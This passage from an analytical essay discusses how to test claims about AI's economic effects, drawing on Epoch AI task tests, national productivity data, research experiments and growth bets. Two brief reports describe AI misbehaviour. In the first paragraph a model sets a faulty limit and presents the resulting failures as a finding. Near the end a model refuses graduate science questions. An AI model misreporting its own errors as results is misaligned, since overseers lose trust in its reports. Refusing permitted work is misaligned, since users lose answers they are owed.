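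There is some evidence that people hand over whole tasks only when AI is nearly perfect at them. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested models on work that staff at Epoch AI do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements on average. Hong and colleagues still count this as failure because a person would have to find and fix every mistake. In one experiment, Astra set a limit so low that 22 percent of its runs couldn't return an answer, then presented those failures as an important finding about the models it was testing.

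By contrast, Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable basic chart in one try, so Epoch now partly automates that step. Hong (2026) tested six newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met the group's standard for employees. These results fit the breadth claim, but they come from one small organisation and concern individual tasks. They don't show how much more Epoch would produce if AI did all of them.

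### What the national figures show

So far AI has had little visible effect on national productivity. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper, finds that adoption is growing quickly but most firms use AI lightly or not at all. US productivity growth has risen in recent years, probably for reasons that predate the spread of generative AI. The effects on jobs look small and mixed, with some signs of change among early-career workers.

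Investment in AI is much easier to see. Carollo and colleagues find that spending on data centres and their equipment has risen sharply, as have the prices of inputs such as memory chips. But this spending doesn't measure automation, because building a data centre adds to output even if nobody uses it.

Everyone should expect AI's economic effects to be small at this stage, whichever claim they believe, because no single system can yet do nearly every job, AI doesn't yet cover most tasks, and it hasn't yet taken over research. Someone who thinks AI will never transform the economy would also expect small effects. Small effects are about equally likely under every view, so seeing them shouldn't change anyone's mind much.

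The effects might also be too small to see. Korinek and colleagues estimated that AI did about 1.4 percent of all work in mid-2026. If it made that work 35 percent more productive, total output would rise by about half a percent, spread over several years. Productivity growth often varies by more than that from year to year.

National figures will become more informative as AI does more of the work. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, people use AI for 30 percent of all work and GDP is 32 percent higher as a result. If people used AI for that much work and growth were still ordinary, the scenario would look wrong and the breadth claim stronger.

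### Experiments on AI research

The most useful measure for testing the research-first claim is how quickly AI improves relative to the chips and people used to improve it. Researchers could track how much less computing it takes each year to reach a fixed test score, then compare that with growth in research computing and in hours of human work. But companies usually add chips, staff and better AI assistants at the same time, so researchers can't tell from these records which one caused the progress. An experiment could change one and hold the others fixed.

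A company might give 10 AI agents a research problem, such as making a small model cheaper to train, and give 1,000 agents the same problem with the same chips for experiments. The agents would run on separate chips. The result depends on σ, here the elasticity of substitution between thinking and experiments. The table uses the earlier formula for research effort, with equal weights.

| σ | 10 times as much thinking | 100 times as much thinking |
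|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3 times the progress | 1.3 times |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 0.7 | 2.4 times | 3.7 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 10 times |

A tenfold increase would barely distinguish a σ of 0.5 from a σ of 0.7, since research progress is hard to measure precisely. A hundredfold increase would distinguish them much better. The company could also run the experiment in reverse by keeping the number of agents fixed and giving some teams a tenth as many chips for experiments.

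Other experiments could test the particular reasons for doubting that the software loop would last:

- **Scale.** Agents look for improvements using only small models, and the company then tries those improvements on a large one. If most of the benefit disappears, small experiments can't replace large ones.
- **Time.** Two groups get the same total computing, but one has to use it in a month and the other has six months. If the faster group achieves much less, research is hard to do in parallel.
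- **Help from AI.** Human teams get a new model at random dates. Comparing their results would show how much it speeds them up, which staff surveys can only guess at.

The third experiment would be the easiest to run, but it would understate the model's effect because teams still waiting for the model would benefit from discoveries made by teams that already had it.

Researchers could also track how much of the job AI can do. The same people could rate Epoch AI's list of more than sixty AI research tasks every few months and count the tasks that still need a person. The length of task that AI can complete is a less reliable guide to work outside coding. On the RLI, the Center for AI Safety found that AI was no less likely to succeed at projects that took people longer, and that it still could not do some work that a skilled person does quickly, such as transcribing music.

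Success in all these experiments would support the research-first claim only for AI itself. Supporting it for the whole economy would require growth to keep accelerating while people still did most other work. That can be tested only if AI takes over research well before most other jobs. If it learns to do both within a year or two of each other, there may never be a clear answer.

### Forecasts with rules for settling them

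Technologists and economists have argued about AI and growth for years. Asterisk Magazine's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) notes that they stay far apart even when they have an incentive to agree, perhaps because they start from different beliefs. Forecasts can at least show later who was right, if the forecasters agree in advance on a threshold, a date and a way to settle disputes.

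*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) describes a bet on whether US output per person, after inflation, will rise at least 15 percent within a year by the end of 2033. William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen staked $60,000 in total that it will, and Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho staked $240,000 that it won't. Betting on fast growth therefore makes money on average if its probability is above 20 percent.

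The terms deal with several ways the result could mislead:

- Output has to be 15 percent above its previous peak. If it fell from 100 to 85 in a recession and recovered to 98 a year later, it would have grown by 15.3 percent, but this wouldn't count.
- The population includes only human beings, even if official statistics one day count AI systems.
- If growth is between 14.5 and 15.5 percent, the bettors wait for the government's third estimate. Later revisions don't reopen the bet.
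- A neutral arbiter decides any dispute, for example if the government stops publishing the figures.

These details could decide the outcome. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, GDP grows by 15.4 percent in 2030. If the population grew by 0.5 percent that year, output per person would rise by 14.8 percent, just below the threshold, but with population growth of 0.3 percent it would be just above. Moll would probably lose in either case, because the bet uses quarterly figures and growth in the best quarter would probably exceed the yearly average.

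The 20 percent isn't necessarily what either side believes. Moll may think the chance is 2 percent and MacAskill 50. People who expect an enormous boom may also care less about winning money during one, so some of them may not bet.

*Explosive Growth Bet*, a post on the economist Bryan Caplan's blog Bet On It, describes a longer bet between Matthew Barnett and Ted Sanders. Barnett wins if world output or world energy use exceeds its previous yearly peak by more than 30 percent in any year before 2043. The energy condition helps if economists can't agree how to measure output, although an economy could grow by using energy more efficiently.

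Forecasts are harder to check when the survey questions are vague. In a Forecasting Research Institute survey of several groups, about 80 percent of each group thought the world would still be broadly similar to today's at the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Clark Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion by 2030* (2026). People could disagree in 2031 about whether that forecast was right. The institute also asked about growth, and the median respondent in every group expected about 2.5 percent a year by 2030, which is much easier to check.

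Jack Clark gave a precise GDP forecast of $44 trillion, but only under "singularity-like conditions". In EconoTimes's account, he doesn't define those conditions or say whether the figure allows for inflation. If GDP reached only $40 trillion, he could reasonably say the conditions hadn't arrived.

Forecasts about single tasks can be checked much sooner. In February 2026, a researcher at Epoch AI gave AI a 10 percent chance of being able to rebuild one of the group's interactive web pages by the end of the year, and a 50 percent chance by late 2027. He gave it a 5 percent chance of writing one of his articles to his satisfaction by the end of 2026. The standard for the article is subjective, but it's clear that he is the judge.

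None of these forecasts distinguishes between the three claims. Two questions that would are:

1. At the end of 2028, with a budget of $100 a project, will the best general model complete at least 10 percentage points more of 500 new paid projects than the best set of specialised systems?
2. Will US TFP growth exceed 3 percent for three years in a row before AI does a quarter of all paid work outside research?

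Supporters of the unity claim should give the first a high probability. Supporters of the research-first claim should give the second a much higher probability than supporters of the breadth claim should. The thresholds are only examples, and a survey would have to measure AI's share of work the same way every year.

### Ways to misread the results

GDP can miss some of what people gain from AI. Phil Trammell explains in an interview with Epoch AI that real GDP isn't a quantity of anything, and that new goods make it especially hard to interpret. Suppose a family stops paying a tutor $40 an hour because a free AI tutor is just as good. They have more money to spend, but the lessons no longer count towards GDP. If AI made many services free, living standards could rise much faster than measured output. Counting things directly, such as patients cured or homes built, would help reveal the gains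 that GDP misses.

What AI can do is also a poor guide to what employers use it for. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that robots or language models could do tasks that take up about 80 percent of working time, though many of the robots work only in limited settings. But robots are cheap enough to compete with people on just 0.3 percent of tasks. If their prices keep falling at the past rate, that share will take 40 years to reach 10 percent. A fair test of the breadth claim therefore has to count the tasks that AI actually does. If it counted the tasks AI could do, AI might seem to cover most work already, and the claim might seem to have failed because growth hasn't surged.

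Counting AI systems can mislead too, since most of a bank's 200 systems might be one general model with different instructions. To check, the bank could give each system new instructions and a job from another department. A general model could often do the job, while a system built only to detect fraud couldn't.

The opposite mistake is to credit one model with work that several did. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes tests by the company Vals AI in which an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered questions that Fable 5 had refused. On a set of graduate-level science questions, the pair scored 93 percent, but Fable 5 scored 56 percent when Vals AI counted the refusals as failures. Any comparison between general and specialised systems should therefore list every model that did part of the work.
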